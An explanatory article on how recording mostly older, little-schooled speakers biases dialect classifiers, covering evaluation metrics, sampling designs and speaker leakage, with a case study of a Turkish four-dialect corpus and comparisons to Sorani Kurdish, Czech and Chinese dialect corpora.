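# Sampling bias in dialect speech corpora: how recording mostly older speakers with little schooling affects dialect classifiers

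## What is a dialect classifier, and who are the speakers behind it?

A dialect classifier is a computer program that assigns a speech recording to one of a fixed list of regional varieties of a language. Researchers call this task dialect identification. Archives can use such programs to catalogue old tapes by region, telephone services to pick a speech recogniser suited to the caller, and auditors to check whether a recogniser makes more mistakes with some regions' speech than with others'.

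The program learns to tell the varieties apart by training on a speech corpus, a collection of recordings with labels such as dialect, speaker and transcript. The task remains hard. *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (Liao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition over 16 Chinese dialects. The best system labelled 83% of clips correctly, averaged over the dialects, and about 80% on a second test set that the organisers kept hidden.

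A dialect classifier's reported accuracy depends on whose voices are in the recordings. Dialect corpora are often small, and their speakers are often older people with little schooling. In one Turkish corpus of four dialects, the researchers ended up with such speakers without planning to. Whether a classifier trained on these speakers also works for their grandchildren depends partly on what the dialect labels mean, how the program assigns them, and how researchers chose the speakers.

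### Accent, dialect and language

In their textbook *Dialectology*, Chambers and Trudgill treat everyone, including speakers of standard English, as a speaker of at least one dialect. They reject the everyday use of "dialect", which often means rustic or incorrect speech. They use "accent" for a way of pronouncing, while dialects also differ in grammar and perhaps vocabulary. A person who says "I done it" therefore speaks a different dialect from a person who says "I did it", however similar their vowels.

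Of the three terms, "language" depends least on linguistic criteria. Whether dialects count as one language or several depends heavily on politics and history, not just on whether their speakers understand one another. Swedes, Norwegians and Danes can readily converse, yet they are counted as speaking three languages, while some speakers of German cannot understand others. Southern Sweden belonged to Denmark until 1658, and its dialects counted as Danish. About forty years after the conquest they counted as Swedish, although the speech itself had not changed.

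Borders between dialects are not firm. Speech changes slightly from one village to the next, and the differences add up. People in neighbouring villages understand one another all along the route, but people at its two ends may not understand one another at all. Linguists call this a dialect continuum. Chambers and Trudgill conclude that the way people divide a continuum and name its parts may often be arbitrary from a purely linguistic point of view.

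A classifier can only choose from a list of dialects, and the people who draw up the list work with the recordings they have. In *Voxlect*, a set of dialect identification tests in many languages, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia its own class because they had so many clips from it. They merged Beijing and Northeastern Mandarin with Standard Mandarin, partly because they had few clips of either. The ChinaVoices organisers kept Northeastern Mandarin separate, and it proved the easiest of their 16 classes to identify, with the top three systems averaging 99% on it. Their list has no class for Standard Mandarin, the variety a program would be most likely to confuse with Northeastern Mandarin.

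The choice of classes therefore affects the score even when the program stays the same. On average, the three best ChinaVoices systems mislabelled 20% of Minnan (Southern Min) clips as Chaoshan, which many linguists count as a branch of Southern Min. Merging the two classes would make all of those errors count as correct.

Someone must also decide which class each speaker belongs to. In *General Northern English*, a study of accents in the north of England, users of a phone app marked their own accent by placing a pin on a map, and the researchers checked nothing further, such as how often a person had moved house. Feng and colleagues warn that many of their labels are also self-reported and may contain errors. *Speaker Profiles*, part of a 2004 handbook on speech corpora from Munich, recommends recruiting speakers by where they went to elementary school, on the grounds that most speakers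 keep the dialect they acquired there and that even experts often disagree about dialect features.

### From recording to label

A computer stores a recording as a series of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of sound. Researchers then cut the recording into short clips. Feng and colleagues discarded clips under 3 seconds, as too short to carry reliable evidence of a dialect, and trimmed those over 15 seconds to 15. Each clip gets its speaker's dialect label, so a clip of a Bavarian farmer is labeled Bavarian even if he says nothing distinctively Bavarian in it.

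Next the program turns each clip into a more compact description. The older method uses fixed formulas to compute acoustic features, commonly mel-frequency cepstral coefficients and prosodic features. The coefficients are a dozen or so numbers that summarise how the energy in a few hundredths of a second of sound is spread across low and high frequencies, while prosodic features capture pitch, loudness and rhythm. The newer method passes the clip through a large model already trained on a great deal of speech and uses the model's internal numbers, called an embedding, as the description. In *North Sámi Dialect Identification with Self-supervised Speech Models*, Kakouros and Hiovain-Asikainen (2023) examined both kinds of description on the four main dialects of North Sámi, many of whose speakers are also bilingual in Norwegian, Swedish or Finnish.

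The last part of the program converts the description into one score per dialect. For each dialect, a simple version multiplies each number in the description by a weight and adds up the products. It then rescales the totals so that they sum to one. A clip might score 0.62 for dialect A, 0.21 for B, 0.12 for C and 0.05 for D. The label is the dialect with the highest score, here A. Some users also keep the scores. Feng and colleagues, for example, used their classifier to sort recordings for a test of speech recognisers and kept only clips whose top score exceeded 0.7.

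During training, the program processes clips with known labels, compares its scores with the right answers, and adjusts the weights slightly each time so that the correct dialect scores higher. This procedure doesn't restrict the program to differences that a linguist would call dialectal. If hoarse voices or microphone noise happen to be more common in the clips of dialect A, they can raise the score for A too.

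A single model can combine the steps. The ChinaVoices challenge's baseline system is a speech recogniser that outputs a dialect label followed by a transcript. It reached 54% on the 16 dialects.

### How researchers score a classifier

Accuracy is the share of clips that receive the right label. Suppose a test set holds 100 clips, 90 from dialect A and 10 from dialect B, and a classifier labels 88 of the A clips and 4 of the B clips correctly. Its accuracy is 92%, only slightly better than the 90% a program would score by answering "A" every time.

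The chance level is the score a program would get by guessing, without analyzing the speech. With equally large classes, it is one divided by the number of classes, so 25% for four dialects. With unequal classes, a program that always names the largest class scores higher than that. *Finnish Dialect Identification* (Hämäläinen, Alnajjar and colleagues, 2021) used about 51,000 sentences from 23 dialects. Random guessing would score about 4% on this data, while always naming the largest dialect, Kaakkois-Häme, would score almost 16%.

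Macro-averaging corrects for this by scoring each dialect separately and averaging the scores, so that a small dialect counts as much as a large one. In the two-dialect example, accuracy is 98% on A and 40% on B, so the macro-averaged accuracy is 69%. The ChinaVoices organisers ranked systems by this measure. A system with a high average can still perform much worse on some dialects than on others. The winner averaged 83%, but its scores ranged from 62% on Kejia (Hakka) to 99% on Northeastern Mandarin.

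The F1 score adds a penalty for handing out a label too freely. It combines precision, the share of clips given a label that truly belong to it, with recall, the share of clips belonging to a dialect that the program finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, the classifier used the label B six times and was right four times, so precision for B is 4/6, or 0.67. It found 4 of the 10 B clips, so recall is 0.40, and F1 is 0.50. The same calculation for A gives an F1 of 0.96. Macro F1, the plain average of the two F1 scores, is 0.73, while accuracy is 92%. One of the classifiers that Feng and colleagues built for varieties of French had a similar gap, with an accuracy of 87% and a macro F1 of 0.71.

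Precision can be higher than recall for one dialect and lower for another. The best Finnish classifier had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of only 0.38 on the dialect of Northern Ostrobothnia, so it was usually right when it gave that label but missed most of the clips in that dialect. For Southern Savo, its precision was 0.60 and its recall 0.97, so it found nearly every clip but also gave the label to many clips of other dialects.

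Speech recognition, the conversion of speech into text, has its own measure, word error rate, which is the number of words that a recogniser wrongly substitutes, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If a person says "the old man drove his goats up the steep hill" and the recogniser returns "the old man drove his coats up steep hill now", it has replaced "goats" with "coats", dropped the second "the" and added "now". That is three errors in ten words, a word error rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words. For Chinese, Liao and colleagues apply the same formula to written characters instead of words.

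### Who the speakers stand for

All of these scores are averages over clips, and they are informative only if the speakers in the test resemble the classifier's target population, the people whose speech it will classify in use. For a provincial health line, this might be everyone in the province who is likely to call.

The most reliable way to learn about a population is a probability sample. The researcher starts from a list of the population's members, called the sampling frame, and picks from it at random so that every member has a known, non-zero chance of being chosen. Because the selection is random, the researcher can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the true value. For example, if a researcher draws 400 speakers at random, tests a classifier on one clip from each, and finds that it is right about 320 of them, its accuracy in the sample is 80%, with a standard error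 of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. Its accuracy in the whole population is therefore probably between 76% and 84%.

Dialect researchers can seldom do this, because no register lists the speakers of a dialect. The textbook chapter *Non-probability sampling* gives the lack of such a list as a good reason to use other sampling designs, but warns that the usual calculation of uncertainty no longer applies to them. The inferences a researcher can draw instead depend on how the speakers got into the sample.

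A convenience sample consists of people who were available. *Sampling Part 2*, from a university textbook on research methods, describes it as perhaps the most basic form of sampling. It can show that something exists or is possible. For example, if one villager uses an old verb ending, the ending has survived. But it can't show how common the ending is, or how well a classifier would do on people who weren't available. The bias also varies with how speakers are found. Zaghouani (2026) points out in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* that dialect corpora drawn from social media may favour younger and urban speakers. Fieldworkers who visit villages in the daytime tend to record older, rural speakers.

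In a purposive sample, the researcher picks people who meet stated criteria, such as being old and never having moved away. Such a sample supports claims about people who meet those criteria, which is often what a dialectologist wants. It cannot show how other people in the region talk, because it does not include them.

A quota sample comes closer to the population. The researcher sets numbers in advance, say ten speakers in each of three age bands in each of four regions, and recruits until every cell is full. The researcher can then compare the groups in the design, but can make estimates for the whole population only by assuming that the recruits in each cell resemble the people in that cell who did not take part. Ten older speakers who all sing in the same choir may not resemble the other older speakers in their region. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* still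 classifies quota surveys as non-probability samples, but ones that can succeed under certain conditions. Lohr (2022), in *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"*, says the researcher should supply evidence that the assumptions hold.

Collecting more data does not make up for a poor choice of speakers. The linguist Douglas Biber gave the classic account of why in *Representativeness in corpus design* (1993). He considers a corpus representative to the extent that it covers the full range of variation in a population. Its builders therefore have to first decide whom and what it should represent, then collect a pilot corpus, measure how language varies within it, and revise the design before collecting more.

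If half of a target population is over 60, and a classifier correctly classifies 90% of these older speakers and 60% of the younger ones, its true accuracy is 75%. A researcher who tests it on 100 older speakers will find an accuracy of roughly 90%, give or take 6 points. Testing 10,000 older speakers will reduce the margin of error to 0.6 points, but the estimate will still be about 15 points too high.

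A data set with many clips may have few speakers, because one person can supply hundreds of clips. *PAID* (2026) studies how to identify a speaker's first language from their accent. Its main data set contains 54,656 clips from 91 people, about 600 each, so it is a sample of 91 for any question about how people differ.

### Dividing the speakers between training and test

Researchers test a classifier on clips that they held back from training. In a speaker-dependent split, clips from the same person appear in both the training set and the test set, so the test measures how well the classifier labels new clips from people it was trained on. If the classifier has learned to associate a person's voice with a dialect, it can label that person's held-back clips correctly without having learned anything about the dialect itself. The resulting inflation of the score is called speaker leakage. In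 a speaker-independent split, each person appears in only one of the two sets, so the test measures how well the classifier works on new people, which is nearly always what a user needs to know.

The ChinaVoices organisers put different people in each of their three sets, which hold roughly 3, 7 and 10 hours of speech per dialect. Where a source corpus had no test set, Feng and colleagues set aside a random 20% of its speakers. Hämäläinen and colleagues instead shuffled the sentences of the Finnish corpus and assigned 70% to training, 15% to development and 15% to the test. They write in their conclusion that the test speakers were absent from the training data, but shuffling sentences doesn't ensure this. The corpus grew out of 50 booklets with two speakers each, so a typical speaker contributed about 500 sentences, and a random split would put some of them in all three sets. The classifier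 that used both sound and transcript scored 85%, against 57% for one that used only the transcript, and some of that gain may come from test speakers' voices also being in the training data.

Speaker-independent splits test a classifier on fewer people, which matters most when the corpus is small. In a corpus of 20 speakers, five for each of four dialects, with 100 clips each, a random split by clip might put about 80 clips from every person in training and 20 in the test, so all 20 people appear in both. A split by speaker that holds out the same share of the data leaves four people in the test, one from each dialect, so the score for each dialect depends on one person.

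## What happened in the Turkish dialect corpus?

In *A Dataset For Turkish Dialect Recognition and Classification with Deep Learning* (2018), Gültekin Işık and Harun Artuner, computer scientists at Hacettepe University, presented what they believed was the first corpus made for training a Turkish dialect classifier. They wanted speech recognisers to identify a speaker's dialect and then switch to a model suited to it. The corpus covers the inland capital Ankara, Alanya on the Mediterranean coast, Trabzon on the Black Sea, and Cyprus.

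The researchers who built the Turkish dialect corpus deliberately recorded old people with little schooling. A later paper reports that they could find no other speakers, but the original papers contradict this.

### Sixteen speakers, chosen for their age

In *Turkish dialect recognition in terms of prosodic by long short-term memory*, a paper written in Turkish, Işık and Artuner (2020) report four speakers for each dialect, 16 in all. They deliberately chose old people with little schooling, most of whom had never left their area, because they say such people are more likely to use the sounds peculiar to a dialect. They give the same rule in English in a second paper, *Derin Öğrenme Mimarilerinde Akustik ve Fonotaktik Öznitelikleri Kullanan Türkçe Ağız Tanıma*, published in July 2020.

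Isam and Hassani (2024) give the contrary account in *Where Are You From?*, a study of Kurdish dialects. They report the same 2.7 hours of audio and the same older, little-schooled speakers, but write that this was "not on purpose". They cite the July paper for this, listing it under "Gültekin", Işık's first name. The mistake may come from that paper's English. Its sentence "Attention was paid to the fact that the selected people are old" could be read as an observation made after the speakers were chosen, though the Turkish sentence is not ambiguous in this way.

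The rule comes from the linguist Nurettin Demir, whose 1998 article on choosing informants, the people whose speech a dialectologist records, is cited by Işık and Artuner. According to *Ağız Çalışmalarında Derleme Konuları ve Kaynak Kişilere Yöneltilecek Sorular*, a Turkish article on dialect fieldwork, Demir's criteria for a suitable informant include schooling and never having left the region. Demir also gave Işık and Artuner unprocessed recordings, so linguists had probably picked these speakers by a dialectologist's criteria before anyone planned to train a classifier on them. Isam and Hassani's version is therefore only slightly right, because Işık and Artuner, both engineers, did work with what linguists could give them, but for the linguists the speakers were a purposive sample.

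Işık and Artuner do not specify in either 2020 paper what ages they counted as "old". They do not give any speaker's age, sex or years of schooling, or say who picked the four people for each dialect or how many they were picked from.

The recordings are of face-to-face interviews, so the speech is spontaneous. Işık and Artuner removed noise and long silences, converted the recordings to 16,000 samples per second, standardised the number of channels and labelled every word. The differing numbers of channels suggest that the interviewers used more than one kind of equipment. Işık and Artuner don't say whether the equipment varied by region. If it did, a classifier could use those differences to tell dialects apart.

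The corpus has 0.8 hours of audio for Ankara, 0.7 for Alanya, 0.65 for Cyprus and 0.55 for Trabzon. The classifiers learned each dialect from four people, with about ten minutes of audio per person. Işık and Artuner cut the recordings into roughly 400 sentences per dialect, each 2 to 3 seconds long. These figures don't fit together well, because 1,600 sentences of that length last about an hour, less than half of the 2.7-hour total.

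### Three kinds of classifier

The first classifier works on spectrograms, which are images of sound with time along one side, frequency along the other, and brightness showing energy. Işık and Artuner fed them to a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters over an image to find local patterns and then scores the four dialects from those patterns. The 2018 version reached 83.3%. For the July 2020 paper, they also tried giving the network only the last half-second or second of each sentence, because they had noticed that pitch tends to rise there in Cyprus and fade in Trabzon.

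The second classifier uses the order of the phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up words, and ignores most of the other information in the recording. The software that Işık and Artuner used to extract phonemes had no Turkish version, so they ran one recogniser trained on English and one trained on Hungarian. In *giyerdik* ("we were wearing"), both recognisers missed the final k, and the English one also missed the opening g. Such errors matter less if a recogniser makes them consistently.

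For each dialect and each recogniser, Işık and Artuner then trained a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence item by item and keeps a memory of earlier items. Its job was to predict the next phoneme. A network trained on Trabzon speech should predict a new Trabzon sentence better than one trained on Ankara speech does, and perplexity (PP) measures how well it predicts:

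PP = 2^H, where H = −(1/N) × log₂ P(c₁, …, c_N)

Here P is the probability that the network gives to the whole sequence of N phonemes, which is the product of the probabilities of each phoneme given the ones before it. Lower perplexity is better. A network that gives every phoneme in a sentence a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. There is one network for each combination of the four dialects and two recognisers, so each sentence has eight perplexities, which a small final program weighs to choose a dialect. This system had the best score on the corpus, 85.1%.

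The third classifier, from the Turkish-language paper, uses only pitch, energy and duration. Işık and Artuner split each sentence into syllable-like pieces and standardised the pitch values to reduce differences between speakers. In one version, they fitted a smooth curve to the pitch and another to the energy in each piece, described each curve by six numbers, added the piece's duration, and gave these 13 numbers to an LSTM. This version was 74.9% accurate. In another, they turned each piece into a code for its vowel, the direction of its pitch and energy, and its length. The code A1S, for example, stands for a short *a* in which pitch and energy both rise. They trained an LSTM for each dialect to predict the next code, which gave 76.2% accuracy. Multiplying the two versions' scores raised the accuracy to 78.7%.

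| Classifier | 0.5 s of speech | 1 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, whole sentence | 83.7% | 84.0% | 84.4% |
| Convolutional network, sentence ending only | 84.0% | 84.2% | – |
| LSTM over phoneme sequences | – | 84.2% | 85.1% |
| Pitch, energy and duration, both versions combined | 69.1% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

The accuracies in the first three rows are too close to rank. If each of about 1,600 sentences was tested once, an accuracy near 85% would have a standard error of 0.9 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the sentences come from only 16 people. Işık and Artuner nevertheless conclude from gaps of 0.2 and 0.3 points that sentence endings work better than whole sentences for short clips. They also conclude from a gap of 0.7 points that phoneme order carries more information than the spectrogram. The gap of about six points between these systems and the one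 that uses pitch, energy and duration is much more likely to be real.

The paper also links the errors to geography, because the classifiers often confuse Alanya with Cyprus, which lies across the water from it. But the convolutional network confused Ankara with Trabzon just as much, although they are hundreds of kilometres apart. For each pair, the error rates in the two directions add up to 11.9 points.

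None of the classifiers has a class for Istanbul speech, the basis of standard Turkish. They would still give one of the four dialect labels to a student from Trabzon who speaks near-standard Turkish on the telephone. Işık (2019), a doctoral thesis on the same four dialects, suggests using dialect recognition in automated voice response systems for telephone callers and to obtain clues in forensic work.

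### Sentences on both sides of the split

Işık and Artuner tested the convolutional network with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the sentences into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, then repeated this with each part as the test and averaged the results. For the phoneme system, they used 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They don't mention keeping each speaker's sentences in the same part or set.

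The second scheme almost certainly put the same speakers in both the training and test sets, so speaker leakage may have inflated the 85.1% result. A speaker-independent test on four dialects needs at least four speakers, who would make up about a quarter of the data if all 16 speakers contributed similar amounts, but the test set was a tenth. Işık and Artuner did not test anyone outside the 16 speakers in either 2020 paper.

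### A broader sample in Sorani Kurdish

Isam and Hassani's own corpus has a far wider range of speakers. It holds more than 29 hours of speech from 107 people, who speak six subdialects of Sorani, a variety of Kurdish spoken mainly in Iraq and Iran. To find speakers, the researchers started with students in university housing in Erbil who spoke the subdialects natively, then travelled to the students' home districts. They prepared 83 questions and adapted them to farmers, shepherds, housewives, students and people with doctorates. Recruiting through students makes this a convenience sample, but it spans ages and levels of schooling.

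Bad winter roads made mountain villages hard to visit, and the researchers used WhatsApp or Telegram to interview people in places they could not reach. If most of those places belong to one or two subdialects, a classifier could recognise those subdialects by the sound of a compressed recording.

Isam and Hassani cut the interviews, which lasted from 6 to 45 minutes, into clips of 1 to 30 seconds. They then ran 225 experiments, combining three kinds of neural network, five clip lengths, five ways of dividing the data and three ways of handling unequal class sizes. An LSTM on 5-second clips scored highest, at 96%, and a convolutional network reached 93%. The researchers give 75% for the simplest network in the abstract but no more than 56% in the detailed results.

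The 96% came from an oversampled data set. The largest class, Pishdari, had 8,172 three-second clips, and the smallest, Garmiani, had 3,566. Random oversampling copies randomly chosen clips from the smaller classes until every class matches the largest, so more than half of the Garmiani clips in the enlarged set were duplicates. The copying doesn't distort the test if it happens after the split and only within the training set. Isam and Hassani describe balancing the data first and splitting it afterwards. In that order, with 80% of the clips in training, about four in five Garmiani test clips would have an exact copy in the training set.

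The copies probably account for only a small part of the score. The LSTM reached 92% on the original, unequal classes and 93% when the researchers deleted clips, rather than copying them, until all classes were as small as Garmiani. The scores for individual subdialects partly fit the suspicion that copying raised the results. Garmiani, which needed the most copies, has the highest F1 score, 0.98, and Pishdari, which needed none, has the lowest, 0.91. But Sulaimani, the second-smallest class, has only 0.92, and Isam and Hassani don't say which run these figures come from.

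Most of the 107 speakers were very likely in both the training and test data, which raises a larger doubt about all 225 experiments. The average speaker talked for 16 minutes, or nearly 200 five-second clips. Isam and Hassani report dividing the clips with a standard software function that assigns them at random. It has no setting for keeping a speaker's clips together, and they describe no separate step for doing so.

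The researchers also played clips to native speakers and reported the results for six, one from each subdialect. Listeners wavered between two subdialects on three clips, though the correct one was always among their answers. The classifier misidentified two of the six.

The Turkish and Sorani scores can't show whether a mixed group of speakers produces a better classifier, because the Sorani corpus is about eleven times as large and has six classes instead of four, and the varieties in one may be easier to tell apart than those in the other. Isam and Hassani chart their speakers' ages and schooling but don't report accuracy by either, so their results don't yet show how well such a classifier works for each group.

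### Turkish classifiers since then

Işık and Artuner trained small networks from scratch on a single ordinary processor, and their scores date from the late 2010s. Turkish recordings of a broader group of speakers already existed when they began. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *IARPA Babel Turkish Language Pack IARPA-babel105b-v0.5* (2016) contains about 213 hours of telephone speech, collected in 2012 from seven dialect regions. Its speakers were 16 to 70 years old, and roughly half were women. The volunteer recordings in Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* are less useful for dialect classification because the Turkish part has concentrated on literary Turkish and defines no dialect variants.

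*A comprehensive Turkish accent/dialect recognition system using acoustic perceptual formants* (2022) has the opposite skew from Işık and Artuner's earlier study. Its speakers were 112 university students, 72 men and 40 women, who read 103 Turkish syllables aloud. The researchers measured formants, the resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish one vowel from another, and divided Turkey into two or three regions. Using only the vowel *e*, a program could tell Mediterranean men from Eastern Anatolian men with 90% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance if the groups were the same size. This is some evidence that young, educated speakers' vowels still differ by region, even when they are reading syllables. But it is a highlighted result for one pair of regions and one sex, and with so many vowels and groupings to try, at least one combination was likely to score well by chance.

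The most recent classifier uses speech from YouTube. For *Classification of Seven Different Dialects Spoken in Seven Geographical Regions of Türkiye*, Bayram and Aydemir (2026) collected 15,889 seconds (about 4.4 hours), with similar amounts from each region. They represented the clips with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients and compared 11 classification methods. The best method reached 89% accuracy, with F1 scores between 80.1% and 96.6%, the highest for Eastern Anatolia. The recordings are of local people in natural conversation, not village interviews, but Bayram and Aydemir gave priority to those likely to reflect regional dialect. Someone from Eastern Anatolia who speaks near-standard Turkish was therefore less likely to be included.

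## Why do so many dialect recordings come from older people with little schooling?

Dialectologists often sought out older people with little schooling because they expected these people's speech to show the least influence from the standard language. Other researchers recorded whoever was at home, willing to talk and still able to speak the dialect, which in many villages also meant older people. Samples collected in these two ways can have the same age distribution, but their speakers may talk quite differently.

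### The speakers dialectologists wanted

Schools teach the standard language, and people pick up more of it when they move away, work in a town or marry someone from elsewhere. Linguists who want to record a dialect with as little of this influence as possible look for people who left school early and never moved. These people tend to be old, because in most countries younger generations have stayed in school longer.

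In their 1980 textbook, Chambers and Trudgill called this type of informant the NORM, short for nonmobile, older, rural male. A person who has never moved should have speech typical of the place, and an older person should preserve the speech of an earlier time. Dialectologists preferred villages because towns bring together people from many areas, and men because they thought women's speech was closer to the standard. Chambers and Trudgill found that NORMs were the majority in surveys from very different countries, and they criticised the choice as too narrow. They noted that young people who had lived in a region all their lives often could not recognise their own speech in its dialect atlas.

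The best-known English example is the Survey of English Dialects. Harold Orton of the University of Leeds and Eugen Dieth of the University of Zurich first discussed it in the 1930s, and work began in 1946. According to Dialect and Heritage, a website about the survey, people were increasingly concerned that social change and mobility would permanently dilute the dialects. Fieldworkers looked for lifelong residents of each village, above all "old men with good teeth", because missing teeth could affect pronunciation.

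Fieldworkers for the Survey of English Dialects visited 313 localities, nearly all rural, with a questionnaire of about 1,300 questions. In *Two Large-scale and Long-term Language Variation Surveys*, Upton and Llamas (1999) report that about 88% of the informants were men, and that a main qualification was having lived little or not at all elsewhere. They accept NORM (nonmobile, older, rural male) as a broadly fair description of the informants, but point out that their ages spanned six decades.

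Upton and Llamas also defend the choice. Orton and Dieth wanted to trace how the sounds and forms of Middle English had developed, so the right people to ask were those who had best preserved old forms. Upton and Llamas think that criticising Orton and Dieth for ignoring social differences misses the point, because they never set out to study these. For a new national survey, however, Upton and Llamas wanted informants from many social groups, mostly in towns, because English society had changed and linguists were asking different questions.

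Even NORMs may not have spoken to fieldworkers as they spoke to their neighbours. Upton and Llamas cite the linguist Johnston's argument that much of the pronunciation in the survey resembles the careful style people use when reading out a list of words.

Czech dialectologists applied a similar rule in the 1960s and 1970s, when they recorded speakers in about 300 places while preparing a national dialect atlas. Šimečková, Karafiát and Plchot, in *Using Machine Learning for Automatic Dialect Detection*, describe the speakers as villagers aged 65 and over who grew up before the First World War. The fieldworkers asked them about village life, local customs, cooking and vanishing crafts. The archive has since grown to 1,741 recordings, or 620 hours.

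The Czech dialectologists were also selective about places. They recorded little in Central Bohemia, the region around Prague, because they thought it linguistically uninteresting. Most of its traditional dialects had already given way to common Czech, a variety spoken across a much wider area. The dialectologists made only occasional recordings in border areas resettled after 1945.

In 2015, the Chinese government launched a project to record the country's dialects and minority languages. *Norms and Standards for Language Resources Protection in China* (2024), a book of the project's survey standards, warns that globalisation and urbanisation could wipe out many dialects. The project has covered more than 1,300 sites, recording 1,000 characters, 1,200 words and 50 sentences at each. Older men read the sentences, according to *Towards Comprehensive Semantic Speech Embeddings for Chinese Dialects*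 (Chang, Shao and colleagues, 2026).

Speech technologists sometimes set rules of this kind too. For *Annotated Speech Corpus for Low Resource Indian Languages* (2022), researchers recorded ten speakers each of Awadhi, Bhojpuri, Braj and Magahi, four languages of northern India. Speakers had to have spent most of their time in the region and to use the language at home, because many people in the cities, especially educated ones, have shifted to Hindi. There was no limit on schooling, and the only age requirement was to be over 18, but the home-language rule makes highly educated city people less likely to qualify. The researchers also recruited through Karya, a phone app that offers paid tasks to people on low incomes, which probably had a similar effect.

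### Who is available

Researchers without such a rule can still end up with older speakers, because they may be the only people left who use the dialect every day. A China Daily report on Chaoshan, a dialect of southern China, describes families in which the older generations often speak only the dialect and the children grow up with Mandarin. Migration has a similar effect, since those who stay behind tend to be older. Shine's *Xie's tale another chapter in saving China's dialects*, a Shanghai news report, attributes the decline of dialects to decades of promoting Mandarin and to people leaving the countryside for work in the cities.

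Fieldworkers also have little time. Bi and Luo (2025) report in China Youth Daily on Fudan University students who spend their holidays recording dialects in Zhejiang and Fujian, working about ten days without a break. The students have to find the most authentic speakers in each town or village. People jokingly describe this job with an idiom that literally means "begging grandfathers and pleading with grandmothers" and is normally used to mean asking everyone for help.

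Many researchers set rules for who can take part, then recruit through whatever contacts they have. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) used interviews with five New Zealand Cantonese speakers. The researchers required speakers to be 65 or over and to have been born in New Zealand or moved there before 1980, and found them through personal networks. The speakers are therefore all older, but which older people took part depended on who the researchers knew. Some are prominent members of the Chinese community, so their schooling and speech may not be typical of their generation.

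The Helsinki linguists who recorded rural English dialects from the 1970s onwards ended up with older speakers because of both their selection criteria and the way they found people. According to VARIENG, a research unit at the University of Helsinki, they took their criteria largely from the Survey of English Dialects. They wanted lifelong residents, though they accepted short absences such as wartime service, and they usually picked from the oldest age group. Most of the men they recorded were farm labourers or did similar work, and most of the women were housewives. The fieldworkers found speakers by asking shopkeepers and using village post offices, which kept lists of pensioners. Recruiting from those lists would have favoured older speakers even without a rule about age.

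### Telling a rule from an accident

If a corpus's documentation gives only the speakers' ages and schooling, a reader can't tell how they were chosen. Suppose 40 people over 65 live in a village, and ten of them have never lived anywhere else. A dialectologist asks the shopkeeper who still talks the old way and records two of the ten. An engineer knocks on doors and records the first two people over 65 who agree to talk. Both corpora then list two speakers in their seventies who left school at 12. But the dialectologist has recorded two of the most traditional speakers in the village, while 30 of the 40 people the engineer could have recorded have lived somewhere else.

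A minimum age among the speakers doesn't show that the researchers deliberately chose older people, because recruiting from a list of pensioners also produces one. The documentation needs to state the selection rule, if there was one, and how the researchers found the speakers. It also helps to know how many people they turned away and where each speaker has lived. For the Turkish corpus, a later paper described a choice as accidental, although the original papers describe it as deliberate.

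A reader also can't infer schooling from age. Researchers recorded four speakers of a dialect from eastern China for *Segmental and suprasegmental encoding of speaker confidence in Wuxi dialect vowels*. They left out young adults because they considered that older people's dialect pronunciation had remained more stable. The speakers' average age was 64, but all four had 12 years of formal education. The Czech archive's catalogue lists each speaker's birthplace, residence, year of birth, gender and occupation, but not schooling, so a researcher comparing speakers by education would have to guess it from their jobs.

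Full documentation lets users discount a speaker who doesn't represent the region he is listed under. *Hubei 1*, an entry in IDEA, an online archive of English accents, lists a 23-year-old university student as a speaker from the Chinese province of Hubei, but it also states that he left for Sydney at the age of six. His recording is therefore weak evidence of how people who live in Hubei speak English.

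### Older speakers in current AI work

Engineers often end up with the speakers that dialectologists chose, because they reuse existing recordings. Chang and colleagues built the YuBao benchmark from the Chinese project's recordings. It has 3,499 recorded sentences, lasting 6 hours and 45 minutes, from 78 sites. Each of seven dialect groups has 11 sites, and one more site represents Standard Mandarin. Chang and colleagues explain that the readers are older men, who are more likely than younger speakers to preserve the features of their dialects.

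The benchmark tests whether a speech model gives similar embeddings to sentences that mean the same thing in different dialects. It takes a sentence from one site and picks the closest match among the 50 or so from another, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. Given a Standard Mandarin sentence, the researchers' model found the right match about 98% of the time in other Mandarin dialects and about 73% of the time in Gan, a group missing from its training data.

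Chang and colleagues want to make language models accessible to the roughly 400 million speakers of Chinese dialects. Their results show that the model can handle older men reading prepared sentences, but they don't cover women, younger people or unscripted talk. If one man read all the sentences at each site, the benchmark has 78 voices, 11 for each dialect group. Although the benchmark doesn't test dialect classifiers, someone could easily use it to do so because the sites have dialect labels.

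Šimečková and colleagues trained a classifier on the Czech archive and tested it on 30 randomly chosen recordings from each of four main dialect groups. It labelled 86% correctly. On 13 smaller subgroups it reached 60%, and an older method reached 68%. All of the test recordings came from the archive, so the scores apply to the kinds of people in it. The researchers put recordings of mixed or non-dialectal speech in a separate class, so the 86% excludes people who mix dialect with a more standard variety. These people may be a large share of those who use such a program today.

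The archive's oldest recordings are further from present-day speech than the phrase "older speakers" suggests. Anyone born before the First World War would be at least 112 in 2026, while a Czech aged 65 was born around 1961 and grew up with radio and television. Šimečková and colleagues find that speakers in the newer recordings tend towards the standard language, though they keep some regional features. Linguists call this loss of local features dialect levelling. The researchers are adding newer material, including more than 300 recordings in 2023, which should make the archive more useful for classifying living speakers.

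### What such recordings can stand in for

A good argument for recording the oldest speakers first is that a linguist can still record today's 20-year-olds in 2046, but probably not today's 85-year-olds. Between 1977 and 1985, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs ran what it called an emergency survey, in which dialect researchers taped conversations across the country. The national language institute NINJAL's *全国方言談話データベース 日本のふるさとことば集成* (2004) describes the tapes as valuable both as evidence of how people used dialect and as a record of traditional dialects that were fast disappearing. A random sample of the population would have been a slower way to collect the rarest forms, since most people in it would not have used them.

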